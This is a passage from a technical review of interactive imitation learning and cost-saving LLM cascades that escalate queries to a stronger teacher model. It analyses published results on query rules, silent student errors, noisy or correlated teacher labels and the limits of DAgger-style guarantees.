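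A student that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar state can therefore still get a label. Haridas and colleagues suggest looking for a measure like this that doesn't depend on the model choosing the action. But once f_pred has trained on a kind of state, such states stop triggering requests to the teacher, even if the student hasn't learned the right action. For the shop, a novelty rule might escalate the first gift-card questions, but not if the dataset already held many questions that looked similar.

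Biré and colleagues tested RND-DAgger on a racing game, Half Cheetah and a maze. They used programs as teachers and ran each method eight times. The selective methods collected a fixed number of labels per round, so the experiment compares the methods on what students learned from those labels and on how often the teacher had to take over.

| Method | Race: success | Half Cheetah: reward | Maze: success | Takeovers (race / Half Cheetah / maze) |
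|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.883 | 2,455 | 0.367 | none |
| DAgger | 0.940 | 2,343 | 0.450 | not counted |
| LazyDAgger | 0.939 | 2,314 | 0.575 | 20,990 / 312 / 1,238 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.952 | 2,489 | 0.626 | 18,391 / 13,883 / 2,871 |
| RND-DAgger | 0.944 | 2,490 | 0.717 | 368 / 708 / 1,214 |

RND-DAgger's students did clearly better only in the maze. The Half Cheetah scores are weak evidence about the value of querying, since behaviour cloning beat DAgger there. The largest difference was in the number of takeovers in the racing game, which matters because each takeover interrupts a human teacher. The version of LazyDAgger in this comparison used the teacher's real actions instead of a trained predictor, so it had more information than it would in practice.

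### Choosing who drives but labelling everything

An uncertainty measure can also determine who controls the car without determining which frames get labels. Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) propose UAIL in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*. It scores each frame using 20 dropout passes, and the score rises when the predicted controls are spread out or change abruptly from the previous frame. If the sum over a short window exceeds a threshold, the human's steering controls the car, and otherwise the student's does. But the human steers throughout, and the algorithm stores their action for every frame. The threshold therefore affects only which states arise, like DAgger's β.

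Twelve people drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, for a total of two hours under each of three conditions. Cui and colleagues then retrained a student on each set of recordings and tested it at junctions in two simulated towns. Before retraining, its success rates were 41 per cent in the first town and 24 per cent in the second. They rose to 58 and 44 per cent with data collected while control switched at random, as in DAgger, and to 74 and 61 per cent with data collected using UAIL. Adding random noise to the human's driving did almost as well as UAIL in the first town, at 73 per cent, but reached only 51 per cent in the second. Each condition had only one round of data collection, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of repeated rounds.

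A second comparison tests the choice of labels more directly. Cui and colleagues started with a set of existing recordings and added either the most uncertain of the remaining ones or an equal amount chosen at random. Adding the uncertain recordings gave success rates of 68 and 51 per cent, compared with 52 and 34 per cent for the random ones. Training on all the recordings gave lower rates than adding the uncertain ones, at 55 and 40 per cent.

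### A human who watches

In HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019), the human teacher decides when to intervene, without an automatic rule. The student drives until the watching human judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the student. Only the human's driving during these recoveries goes into the dataset, and the next student trains on all the data collected so far.

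The student is an ensemble, and the algorithm records the ensemble's disagreement, or "doubt", at each takeover. The doubt threshold is the average over the last quarter of takeovers. The experiments used this threshold to assess the finished student, not to choose which inputs to label.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All methods started from a student trained on 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's students collided and left the road less often than DAgger's and improved more steadily. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger student never collided or left the road in the first 5,000 samples. DAgger's student collided once and left the road once, and the cloned student collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that these road tests are too small to be strong statistical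 evidence.

Since the methods used similar numbers of labels, HG-DAgger's advantage must come from which inputs were labeled or how good the labels were. Kelly and colleagues suspect that label quality made the difference, because a driver who shares control with a program feels the car respond late and starts to overcorrect.

A human observer can notice a mistake however confident the student is. For example, the observer can see that the car is heading straight for an obstacle even if every network in the ensemble agrees. SafeDAgger and DADAgger miss such mistakes when their own signals look normal. However, someone must watch every run from start to finish, and Kelly and colleagues rule out the method for tasks where the human can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

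Even an alert observer may step in late. The mistake that led to the danger, such as the shop student's wrong order lookup, may then get no label. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) notes that research on automatic takeovers has focused on whether the teacher is needed and has rarely studied the timing of the takeover separately.

Biré and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, with a human teacher in their racing game. RND-DAgger and HG-DAgger produced similar students from roughly the same number of demonstrations, but RND-DAgger took less of the human's time because the game could run at high speed until the novelty measure triggered a request for help. Constant watching brought no visible benefit on this task. However, one racing game is a narrow test, and the students' failures may mostly have occurred in states that the novelty measure could detect.

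Having a supervisor watch for errors would help the shop even less. A passenger can see at a glance that a car is drifting, but a supervisor would have to read each answer and know the returns policy to spot the gift-card error, which is nearly as much work as answering the questions. Customer complaints are a form of human gating that takes the shop less work, but they arrive only when a customer realises that the answer was wrong.

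Confidence-Based Autonomy, an earlier algorithm that Kelly and colleagues cite, combines the two triggers. The student asks for help when its confidence is low, and the teacher can step in at any other time. Kelly and colleagues chose not to follow this approach because the student's requests bring back the frequent switching that makes people drive worse.

### What happens to DAgger's guarantee

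DAgger's theorem bounds the student's average error over all the states it visits, and it relies on a label in each of them. A method that trains only on flagged states can at best guarantee the same for flagged states. Suppose a student flags 10 per cent of the states it visits and, after retraining, is wrong in 1 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. Its overall error rate is 4.6 per cent. For a task of 100 steps in which each mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss, DAgger's bound on the extra loss is 4.6. An operator who saw only the flagged states would calculate a bound of 1, because the error rate in those states is 1 per cent.

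Zhang and Cho nevertheless claim that SafeDAgger "inherits much of the theoretical guarantees". They argue that operators can gradually raise τ, and that once τ exceeds every possible difference between student and teacher, SafeDAgger becomes DAgger with the student always driving. The student would always drive at that point, but the classifier would also rate every state safe and step 4 would discard them all, so the teacher would label nothing. If τ is low enough to make every state unsafe, the teacher labels everything but also always drives, which is behaviour cloning. No fixed value of τ reproduces DAgger, which needs the teacher to label the states in which the student drives.

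Cui and colleagues claim DAgger's no-regret guarantee for UAIL too. Their claim is better supported, since UAIL labels every frame. But DAgger's theorem also requires the teacher's share of the driving to shrink toward zero over the rounds. In UAIL that share depends on the uncertainty score, so it isn't guaranteed to shrink.

Kelly and colleagues give no guarantee for HG-DAgger, though they say that earlier query-saving methods, including SafeDAgger, preserve strong guarantees. Biré and colleagues report experiments but no theorem, as do Haridas and colleagues. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a low achievable loss at the visited states as one of the conditions for DAgger's bounds. None of the papers on these selective methods mentions that skipping labels leaves this condition unchecked. Hanczor comes closest, observing that most theory of *active learning*, the study of how to choose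 what to label, assumes that new inputs come from a fixed distribution, which they don't in imitation learning.

### Errors in the states without labels

In the DADAgger experiments, Haridas and colleagues sometimes saw the student make wrong predictions with high confidence. They describe how the student could get stuck, failing in the same state round after round because the algorithm doesn't sample it. In one experiment that started with no data, 30 of the 50 rounds ended in similar failures. They take this as a possible sign of the problem but did not label the skipped states to confirm it.

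In HG-DAgger's road simulations, Kelly and colleagues started the finished student in states where its doubt was below the learned threshold and in states where it was above. The student had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from low-doubt states and 7.5 when it started from high-doubt ones. Doubt was therefore a useful signal, but some runs that began in low-doubt states still ended in collisions. These figures describe one finished student, so they can't show whether the same confident errors persist from round to round.

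Two papers from 2026 use other signals to decide when to ask for help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, a robot first asks a human to clarify the task and requests a physical takeover only if none of its candidate actions would work. This method had a lower intervention rate than HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger in a block-insertion task, with each question counted as one step of intervention. The experiment then used the collected data to improve the robot's policy and deployed it again. *Reward-DAgger* uses a separate model's estimate of task progress to decide when to call the teacher, and collects a fixed number of corrections in each round. The estimate could catch a student that is confident but making no progress. Its simulated tests of repeated learning used four tasks in which the teacher could reliably recover from the student's failures, and a late takeover does the least harm in such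 tasks.

Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, track missed errors over many rounds. When their robot asks for help, it shows the teacher what it was about to do, so the teacher can record whether that plan would have failed. The share of the student's failures that lead to a query is the rule's *sensitivity*. The operator sets a target for it, and the algorithm keeps moving the uncertainty threshold to stay on target. Because failures without a query are invisible to it, the algorithm also queries some inputs at random and uses the results to estimate how often the student fails at each level of uncertainty. If p is the probability of a random query and s the sensitivity of the threshold alone, then

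total sensitivity = s + p(1 − s)

With p = 0.2 and a target of 0.9, the threshold itself has to catch 87.5 per cent of failures.

Luijkx and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits, retraining the student more than 90 times as new images arrived. The measured sensitivity followed all nine targets, from 0.1 to 0.9. They then trained a simulated robot arm to pick and place objects according to written instructions, with a target of 0.9 and 300 demonstrations per student. Sensitivity stayed close to the target on all four types of task. The students did at least as well as those trained with SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and the teacher had to construct far fewer demonstrations because it could often approve the robot's plan instead. Results were similar for a real arm that inserted bolts into a model engine over 150 demonstrations.

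When a query uncovers a confident failure, the algorithm gives it extra weight in retraining. But at a sensitivity of 0.9, the algorithm still makes no query for one failure in ten. Like calibration, sensitivity is an average, so these misses could all come from one type of instruction.

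## Language-model systems that retrain on escalated queries

In 2023, two research groups applied the escalation loop to commercial language models, whose providers charge for every call. The groups aimed to pay for fewer calls without giving users noticeably worse answers. Each query in these systems is a separate one-step task, so the drift that DAgger corrects does not arise.

### Neural caching

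*Neural caching* trains a student on a teacher's stored answers so that it can also answer new queries, whereas an ordinary cache only returns a stored answer when the same query comes again. *Cache me if you Can* (Stogiannidis, Vassos and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for small businesses whose customers send many similar messages. The teacher was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the student was either a small neural network or a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar stored examples. On two tasks, recognising what a customer wants and judging the sentiment of a text, the system cut costs substantially and performed only slightly worse than the teacher.

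*Cache & Distil* (Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) compared escalation rules using T5-base, a small language model, as the student and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher. It used four classification tasks: naming the emotion in a personal report (ISEAR), judging film reviews (RT-Polarity), checking factual claims (FEVER) and answering multiple-choice science questions (Openbook).

The student started with 100 or 1,000 of the teacher's labels, depending on the task. Queries then arrived one at a time, and the system could make a fixed number of calls to the teacher. After every 1,000 queries, the system reset the student to its original pretrained state and retrained it on all the teacher's labels so far. Once the calls ran out, the student answered every remaining query, even when its confidence was low.

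The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four tasks and a range of budgets. *Online accuracy* covers every answer users received, whether from the student or the teacher. The last column gives the final student's accuracy on separate test questions, without the teacher.

| Escalation rule | Queries that go to the teacher | Online accuracy | Final student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share, spread over the whole stream | 72.8 | – |
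| Front-loading | Every query until the budget runs out | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Coreset | Those unlike any query the teacher has labelled | 73.9 | 70.0 |
| Entropy | Those where the student spreads its probability widely | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| Margin sampling | Those where the student's top two answers are close | 75.7 | 70.1 |
| Query by committee | Those where earlier students disagree with the current one | 75.5 | 70.6 |

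Margin sampling had the highest online accuracy, just ahead of query by committee. It calculates

margin(x) = log P(k₁ | x) − log P(k₂ | x)

where k₁ and k₂ are the student's first and second choices, and escalates x if the margin is small. The threshold in these runs was 5. With natural logarithms, this means that the student answered alone only if it thought its first choice about 150 times as likely as its second. When Ramírez and colleagues retrained the student every 100 queries, the two rules were again almost level, at 75.8 and 75.9 per cent. Coreset, the rule closest to the similarity look-up in existing caching tools, did worse than simply spending the budget at the start.

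The final students scored almost the same under every rule. Because the queries came in random order, front-loading amounts to training on a random sample, and its student scored 70.2 per cent. Students trained on queries they were unsure about scored between 70.1 and 70.6 per cent. Escalating those queries therefore helped users mainly because the teacher answered questions that the student would have got wrong. Training on the resulting labels improved the student little more than training on random ones would have. On FEVER, margin sampling had the best online accuracy of any rule but produced the worst final student.

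Retraining itself seemed to help. On FEVER and Openbook, where the first student had 1,000 labels both with and without later retraining, margin sampling's online accuracy was 2.8 and 2.3 points higher, respectively, with retraining.

### Two students in front of the teacher

*Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) arranges two students and a teacher in order of cost. The first student, logistic regression, is a simple statistical classifier that receives each input first. The second is BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, and the teacher is GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each student has a *deferral function*, a small neural network that uses the student's predicted probabilities to estimate how likely the student's answer is to be wrong.

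1. An input arrives at logistic regression. With probability β, the system skips both students and sends it straight to GPT-3.5.
2. Otherwise, logistic regression gives a probability for each label, and its deferral function turns these into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or less, the system returns the most probable label and stops.
3. If the score is higher, the input moves on to BERT, which goes through the same two steps. The random jump can happen here too.
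4. If the input reaches GPT-3.5, the system returns GPT-3.5's answer and adds the input and answer to the pooled dataset.
5. Both students train on the pooled dataset.
6. The deferral functions train on the inputs that GPT-3.5 answered, learning to predict where each student disagreed with it.
7. The system reduces β and takes the next input.

The algorithm tries to minimise the sum of the prediction loss on its answers and a penalty of μc_{i+1} for each input it passes to model i + 1, where c_{i+1} reflects how expensive that model is. The operator raises μ to save money and lowers it to gain accuracy.

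Nie and colleagues take the random jump from DAgger, where the teacher labels every state regardless of β. Their cascade instead labels an input only if GPT-3.5 answers it, so β affects which inputs get labelled. With β at 0, the cascade would label only the inputs that both students had deferred. The jump is its only way of checking an input that a student would have answered confidently, and jumps become rarer as β shrinks.

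The deferral functions depend on the same labels. Once the jumps have almost stopped, BERT's deferral function gets hardly any new examples of the BERT predictions it accepts, even though BERT keeps changing. When logistic regression defers and BERT answers, the input never reaches GPT-3.5 and gets no label, so logistic regression's deferral function learns mostly from inputs that BERT also deferred.

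More labels can improve a deferral function only so far, because it uses only the student's probabilities, not the query. Suppose the shop's student gives 99 per cent to a wrong answer about gift cards and to a right answer about opening hours. If the other probabilities match too, the deferral function must treat the two questions alike. Since most answers at 99 per cent are correct, it will accept both answers, even after GPT-3.5 has labelled many gift-card questions. Those labels can help here only if the student is retrained on them.

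### How well the cascade worked

Nie and colleagues ran the cascade on four streams. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of them, at the smallest and largest budgets the paper lists. The "fixed mix" uses the same models with set probabilities instead of deferral functions. The "BERT alone" column shows results for a BERT model that was trained in advance on the same number of GPT-3.5 labels and then answered every query itself.

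| Task and test inputs | GPT-3.5 calls | Cascade | Fixed mix | BERT alone | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 12,500 | 1,300 | 87.95 | 86.73 | 85.28 | 94.15 |
| | 5,200 | 93.01 | 89.95 | 90.19 | 94.15 |
| ISEAR emotions, about 3,800 | 1,200 | 60.78 | 56.56 | 61.49 | 70.34 |
| | 2,700 | 69.75 | 61.78 | 63.37 | 70.34 |
| FEVER claims, about 3,300 | 700 | 61.95 | 61.69 | 61.70 | 79.98 |
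| | 2,800 | 78.49 | 76.67 | 70.82 | 79.98 |

The cascade beat the fixed mix every time, so the deferral functions were picking useful inputs to escalate. The savings depended heavily on the task. In one IMDB run, GPT-3.5 handled all of the first 160 reviews, but only about 30 per cent of incoming reviews after some 4,000 had arrived. Accuracy stayed close to GPT-3.5's at about 70 per cent lower cost. On FEVER, where the students lacked the knowledge to check claims, a run that was about as accurate as GPT-3.5 saved only about 20 per cent.

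With 1,200 calls on ISEAR, the cascade did slightly worse than BERT alone, even though GPT-3.5 answered almost a third of the cascade's inputs. BERT alone had finished training before the test began, whereas the cascade's students answered while still training, so users received their early mistakes.

The most striking saving was on HateSpeech, a stream of about 5,350 forum posts. With 507 calls to GPT-3.5, the cascade had an accuracy of 82.66 per cent, against 83.34 for GPT-3.5 alone. But HateSpeech has about eight harmless posts for every hateful one, so labelling every post harmless would give an accuracy of about 89 per cent. Recall, the share of hateful posts a system catches, is more informative, and it was 82.36 per cent for the cascade and 83.28 for GPT-3.5.

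If the test posts had the same mix as the whole dataset, about 600 were hateful and the cascade missed about 105 of them. The published figures don't show how many of those the students misclassified without escalating and how many GPT-3.5 misclassified after escalation.

The number of silent errors on FEVER can be roughly estimated by assuming that GPT-3.5 judged about 80 per cent of the claims that reached it correctly, as it did on the whole test set. For the cascade to score 61.95 per cent with 700 calls, the students must then have got only about 57 per cent of the remaining claims right, when guessing would give 50. That makes about 1,100 silent errors, or a third of the stream. With 2,800 calls, the same calculation gives about 140, mostly because the students answered only about 450 claims.

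### Holding back the comedies

Nie and colleagues also tested what happens when a new kind of input appears late. They moved all 8,140 reviews of comedies, out of 25,000 reviews in the IMDB data, to the last third of the stream. Average accuracy across budgets rose slightly, from 90.77 to 90.85 per cent with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and from 90.97 to 91.46 per cent with Llama 2 70B. Sorting the reviews from shortest to longest lowered average accuracy by at most about half a point.

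This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing for blind spots. The random jumps are most frequent at the start, before any comedies appear, so if the students were confidently wrong about the comedies when they reached them, few jumps would be left to reveal it. Comedies were a third of the stream, so a collapse in accuracy on them would have shown up in the average. A smaller drop might not have, because losing three points on comedies would lower the average by only one. The comparison doesn't include separate accuracy figures for comedies, or for the comedies that the students answered alone. The change was also mild, because reviewers praise and criticize comedies in much the same language as other films.

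### Does the guarantee cover unlabelled inputs?

The paper claims a no-regret guarantee like DAgger's, measured against the best fixed cascade in hindsight. Regret is summed over every input in the stream, whether or not GPT-3.5 answered it, so a confident mistake about a gift card would count. However, the proof requires information that the algorithm doesn't have.

It starts with a simpler system that uses each model with a fixed probability. After each input t, the model's parameters m change by a step of gradient descent (followed by a correction that keeps them within an allowed range):

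m_{t+1} = m_t − η_t ∇c_t(m_t), with η_t = 1/√t

Here c_t is the loss on input t, and ∇c_t is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The total regret after T inputs is then at most

‖M‖²√T / 2 + (√T − ½)‖∇c‖²

where ‖M‖ is the largest distance between two allowed settings of the parameters and ‖∇c‖ is the size of the largest gradient. The bound grows like √T, so the average regret per input goes to 0.

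Calculating ∇c_t requires the correct label for input t, which the system has only if GPT-3.5 answered. When a student answers, the actual algorithm trains on stored examples instead. Appendix A of the paper doesn't explain why this should work as well, and it may not, because the stored examples are mostly ones that were hard for the students. The regret in the theorem includes errors on unlabelled inputs, but the proof bounds it only for an algorithm that has access to those errors.

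The step from the simpler system to the cascade has another weakness. The proof assumes that each student's loss settles at some minimum ε_i, and concludes that the best deferral rule is to never defer if ε_i is below μc_{i+1} and to always defer otherwise. This rule treats every input alike, although a cascade is meant to defer only the inputs that need a stronger model. And if logistic regression never deferred, the only new labels would come from the random jumps, which become rarer over time. As with DAgger, the proof also assumes a convex loss, but BERT's loss isn't convex.

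### A memory instead of retraining

Many businesses use even their cheaper model through a paid service and can't retrain it. More recent systems instead give the student a memory of the teacher's work. *Cache-of-Thought* (2025), built for models that answer questions about images, stores the teacher's answers and puts similar past cases into the student's prompt. Calling the teacher more often costs more but fills the memory faster.

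*From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a revision of a 2025 paper) describes Inter-Cascade, a system that stores general advice as well as answers. When the student escalates a query, the teacher answers it and also writes a *strategy*, a short explanation of how to solve that kind of problem. For each new query, the system finds the two most similar past queries and adds their strategies to the student's prompt. The student then answers if its confidence, measured from the probabilities of the words it produces, is above a threshold, and escalates the query otherwise.

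The memory holds strategies only for queries that the student escalated, so it has the same gap as an aggregated dataset. But the system consults the memory before the student decides whether to escalate, so the student can receive advice on queries it would otherwise have answered confidently. For example, the system might attach the teacher's advice on vouchers to a gift-card question, and the student might then avoid a mistake.

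Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the student and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the teacher. They compared Inter-Cascade with an existing cascade by Jung and colleagues that has no memory. On 20,000 problems from MetaMath, a much larger collection of mathematics problems that includes many rewordings of the same question, accuracy rose from 65.2 to 71.6 per cent and the share of escalated queries fell from 49.3 to 23.7 per cent. Fees fell by about half, although the longer prompts more than doubled the number of words the student had to process. On multiple-choice questions about NASA's history, which aren't rewordings of one another, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points and escalations fell from 26.7 to 22.5 per cent.

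The advice mattered more than the stored answers. When the memory held only past questions and answers, the student escalated 57 per cent of the MetaMath problems, more than it did with no memory, and its own accuracy on the NASA questions fell from 66 to 28 per cent.

Strategies chosen at random did much less damage. On the NASA questions, they made the student slightly less accurate than it was with no memory (65.2 against 66.2 per cent), but it also escalated slightly less (25.1 against 26.7 per cent). These differences are small, but they suggest that irrelevant advice can make a student more confident without making it more accurate.

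Inter-Cascade never retrains the student. Wu and colleagues propose periodically fine-tuning it on the stored queries and answers, which would complete the escalation loop, but they don't test this.

### Silent errors behind the accuracy figures

Ramírez and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both report the accuracy of the whole system, but not how many of the students' unescalated answers were wrong. Ramírez and colleagues also report the final student's accuracy and, for Openbook, plot student and teacher accuracy against the student's margin. The teacher outperformed the student most where the margin was small, which supports escalating those questions. But the plot doesn't show whether the student's high-margin errors were all of one type, or whether they persisted across retrainings.

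Ramírez and colleagues could have counted silent errors directly, because the benchmarks come with correct answers and the team had already collected the teacher's answer to every query to simulate the stream.

Wu and colleagues don't report silent errors either, but they do give the share of queries that the student kept and answered correctly. Subtracting this from the share it kept gives the share of silent errors. The table shows the results for the five benchmarks on which every query received an answer. Each cell gives silent errors as a percentage of all queries, first without the memory and then with it.

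| Benchmark | Escalated | Kept and wrong | Escalated and wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | 49.3 → 23.7 | 22.2 → 22.3 | 12.6 → 6.2 | 65.2 → 71.6 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 18.7 → 2.6 | 23.1 → 23.7 | 5.2 → 0.7 | 71.7 → 75.7 |
| NASA history | 26.7 → 22.5 | 18.0 → 19.1 | 10.2 → 8.3 | 71.9 → 72.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed) | 33.0 → 23.8 | 27.6 → 29.6 | 8.2 → 6.1 | 64.1 → 64.3 |
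| BarExamQA (law) | 23.2 → 21.7 | 37.0 → 35.0 | 5.6 → 6.3 | 57.4 → 58.7 |

On MetaMath, overall accuracy rose by more than six points, but silent errors did not fall. The whole gain came from fewer teacher errors (the third column). The teacher was wrong on about a quarter of the problems it received, and with the memory it received half as many. The student answered the other half itself and got enough of them right that its total of silent errors did not change. The same happened on the medical questions. On the NASA and BIG-Bench questions, overall accuracy improved but silent errors rose. Silent errors fell only on the law test, which had just 859 questions.

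These comparisons don't hold the student's share of the work fixed, so in one respect they understate how much Inter-Cascade improved the student. The student kept 76 per cent of the MetaMath problems instead of 51, and its error rate on those it kept fell from 44 to 29 per cent. But about the same number of users still received a wrong answer that no stronger model had checked.

A similar calculation is possible for two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM-Plus and GSM8K, although the system left some of their queries unanswered. Silent errors fell from 35.8 to 33.7 per cent on GSM-Plus and from 30.9 to 30.3 per cent on GSM8K. A third set, GSM-Symbolic, is harder to use because its published rates imply that the teacher gave more correct answers than it gave answers in total. The figures are consistent in a second experiment on GSM-Symbolic, which used stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash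 as the student and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher. Silent errors fell from 17.5 to 13.3 per cent, the largest fall in any of the tests, even though the student also answered more of the problems itself.

Wu and colleagues also give a theorem on how strategies affect the student's reliability. Suppose that n queries pass the confidence threshold without strategies and x of those answers are wrong. With strategies, bn queries pass and εx of the answers are wrong. The theorem states that if b is at least 1 and ε is at most 1, the upper bound on the student's error rate, at a given level of statistical confidence, does not rise. This is true but unsurprising, because the condition on ε already requires that confident errors don't increase, which is what an operator worried about blind spots would want proved.

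The assumption also fails in some of the experiments. The ratio of silent errors with the memory to silent errors without it, which gives ε directly, is about 1.03 for the medical questions, 1.06 for NASA history and 1.07 for BIG-Bench Hard.

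## What the labels teach: teacher errors, old labels and a student of limited size

The teacher's answer to an escalated question should help the next student get that question right, but the answer may be wrong, a later teacher may give a better one, or the student may be too small to learn it.

### When the teacher is wrong

An escalation rule picks out inputs that are hard for the student, and these are often hard for the teacher too. Baykal, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Active Distillation*, showed this with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The teacher was right on 60.7 per cent of images and the student on 49.4 per cent. They sorted the images by the student's margin, here the gap in probability between its top two answers. The teacher was highly accurate where the margin was wide, but tended to be wrong where it was narrow. A loop that escalates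 narrow-margin inputs therefore collects worse labels than the teacher's overall accuracy suggests.

Training on wrong labels can make a student more confident in wrong answers and harder to correct later, a problem known as *confirmation bias*. In an escalation loop, the added confidence also stops the student from escalating similar inputs. If the teacher misapplies the returns policy to a few voucher questions, the next student may answer all such questions wrongly and no longer escalate any of them.

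In *Knowledge Distillation with Noisy Labels for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), average scores on a set of language tasks fell by 25.1 per cent for the teachers and 24.7 per cent for ordinary distilled students when 50 per cent of the labels in the training data were noisy. These figures don't isolate the effect of the teacher's mistakes, because the training data was noisy for both.

Baykal and colleagues ran a more direct test. They compared a student trained on the lowest-margin images with one trained on the lowest-margin images that the teacher had labelled correctly. The second student did significantly better. Operators can't copy this method, because they don't know which labels are correct, so Baykal and colleagues treat the choice of inputs as a game against an adversary. Each input i brings a gain g_i (one minus its margin) if the teacher labels it correctly and a loss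 ℓ_i if not. The adversary knows the sampling probabilities and decides which m inputs the teacher gets wrong. The best defence samples only from the k inputs with the highest gains, with probabilities

p_i = 1 / (H(g_i + ℓ_i)), where H = Σ_{j≤k} 1/(g_j + ℓ_j)

This makes p_i(g_i + ℓ_i) equal for all k inputs, so the adversary does the same damage whichever one it picks. The more errors the operators expect, the larger k becomes. Baykal and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ways of choosing inputs on standard benchmarks.

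The shop has less choice about what to send, because a customer is waiting for an answer, but it can still choose which of the teacher's answers to train on. *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (2022) reports that removing the teacher's wrong labels helped the student on CIFAR-10, and proposes giving doubtful labels less weight. *SLaM* (2023) lists several filters that rely on the teacher's uncertainty, but these would let through any mistake the teacher makes confidently.

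The student can also help identify the teacher's wrong labels. According to *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023), students tend to fit correct labels better than wrong ones. The paper's method trains a second model on the well-fitted labels and uses it to relabel the rest. The method did better than strong alternatives on two datasets when labels were scarce. But a small student may also struggle to fit a correct label on a hard question, and the second model might then replace that label with a wrong one.

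### Mistakes the student and teacher share

Operators could also have several teachers vote on each label. *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (2025) notes that voting can make labels more reliable but is expensive, and proposes consulting only some of the available models on each input. Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 and 13 per cent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.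 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Suppose the shop's student escalates 200 questions, 80 of which it would have got wrong, and the teacher also gets 20 of those 80 wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those 20, then 12 of the teacher's labels repeat the student's mistakes. To the operators, these labels seem to confirm that the student was right, and retraining makes the student more confident in the 12 wrong answers. The real number could be much higher or lower, because 60 per cent is an average over many pairs of models. The figure was 97 per cent for one pair in which one model was apparently built from the other.

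### A teacher made of copies of the student

The risk is greatest in iterated amplification, where the student helps produce its own labels. One task in Christiano and colleagues' experiments was to find where an item ends up after k repetitions of the same shuffle. For 2k repetitions, the amplified system uses the student to find the position after the first k, then uses it again to find the position after another k. If the student is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the system is right only about 90 per cent of the time. The drop in the experiments was milder, with the amplified system slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the student was at the level below.

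The student still learned the task, because the system could answer the simplest questions without the student's help. It could work out two or three repetitions from single-step look-ups, which always returned the correct answer. The student learned those cases first, which improved the labels for the next level.

The amplified system also caught some errors by checking for consistency. In the shortest-path task, it queried the student for the first stop on the route from x to y, then looked up whether that stop was next to x. If it wasn't, the system returned a question mark instead of a distance. But a stop next to x but on a longer route would pass this check, and the distance in the label could then be too large.

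Suppose the shop's teacher is a manager who consults copies of the student. A customer asks about a bundle that includes a gift card, and the student escalates. The manager asks one copy whether customers can return gift cards for cash, gets the usual confident but wrong "yes", and bases the reply on it. The mistake is now in the dataset as the teacher's answer. Asking five copies wouldn't help much, because they all have the same weights. The manager needs a source that doesn't depend on the student, such as the text of the returns policy.

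### Labels from an earlier teacher

The teacher in DAgger never changes, so its old labels are as good as its new ones. In iterated amplification the teacher improves along with the student, and a company may switch to a better commercial model as its teacher. Suppose the teacher's error rate on hard questions falls in equal steps from 50 per cent in round 1 to 5 per cent in round 10, with the same number of labels each round. After round 10, 27.5 per cent of all the labels collected are wrong, although only 5 per cent of the newest ones are.

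Keeping old labels requires no more calls to the teacher, but each new student trains on the old mistakes as well as the corrections. Christiano and colleagues, whose student starts out answering at random, instead discard old examples as new ones arrive. Constantly producing new labels roughly doubled the computation per question compared with training on ready-made correct answers.

They could discard examples safely because their training questions kept coming from the same distribution, including kinds that the student had already mastered. But in an escalation loop, once the shop's student has learned to answer voucher questions, it stops escalating them and no new labels for them arrive. If the operators then discard the old labels, the next student may lose the skill. It might become unsure and escalate voucher questions again, which would repair the damage after some extra escalations,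 or it might answer them confidently but wrongly.

The third option is to send old inputs to the current teacher again. Relabelling everything from ten equal rounds takes as many calls as the ten rounds did. Relabelling only the examples where the current student confidently disagrees with the stored label would take fewer calls, but it would miss the old errors the student has already learned, because the student agrees with those labels.

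Christiano and colleagues didn't compare discarding with the other two policies, and the experiments with language-model cascades couldn't test this because each used the same teacher throughout. Corrections would be easier to apply in a system with a memory, such as the Inter-Cascade of Wu and colleagues. Operators could replace one outdated piece of advice without retraining, though they would still have to find out which advice was outdated.

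### Hard questions in a small student's training data

A correct, recent label can still be of no use to a small student, because some questions may need more reasoning steps than it can carry out or more facts than it can store. Further rounds of retraining won't remove this part of its error, which the analysis of DAgger calls ε_N. Ideally, the student keeps escalating these questions.

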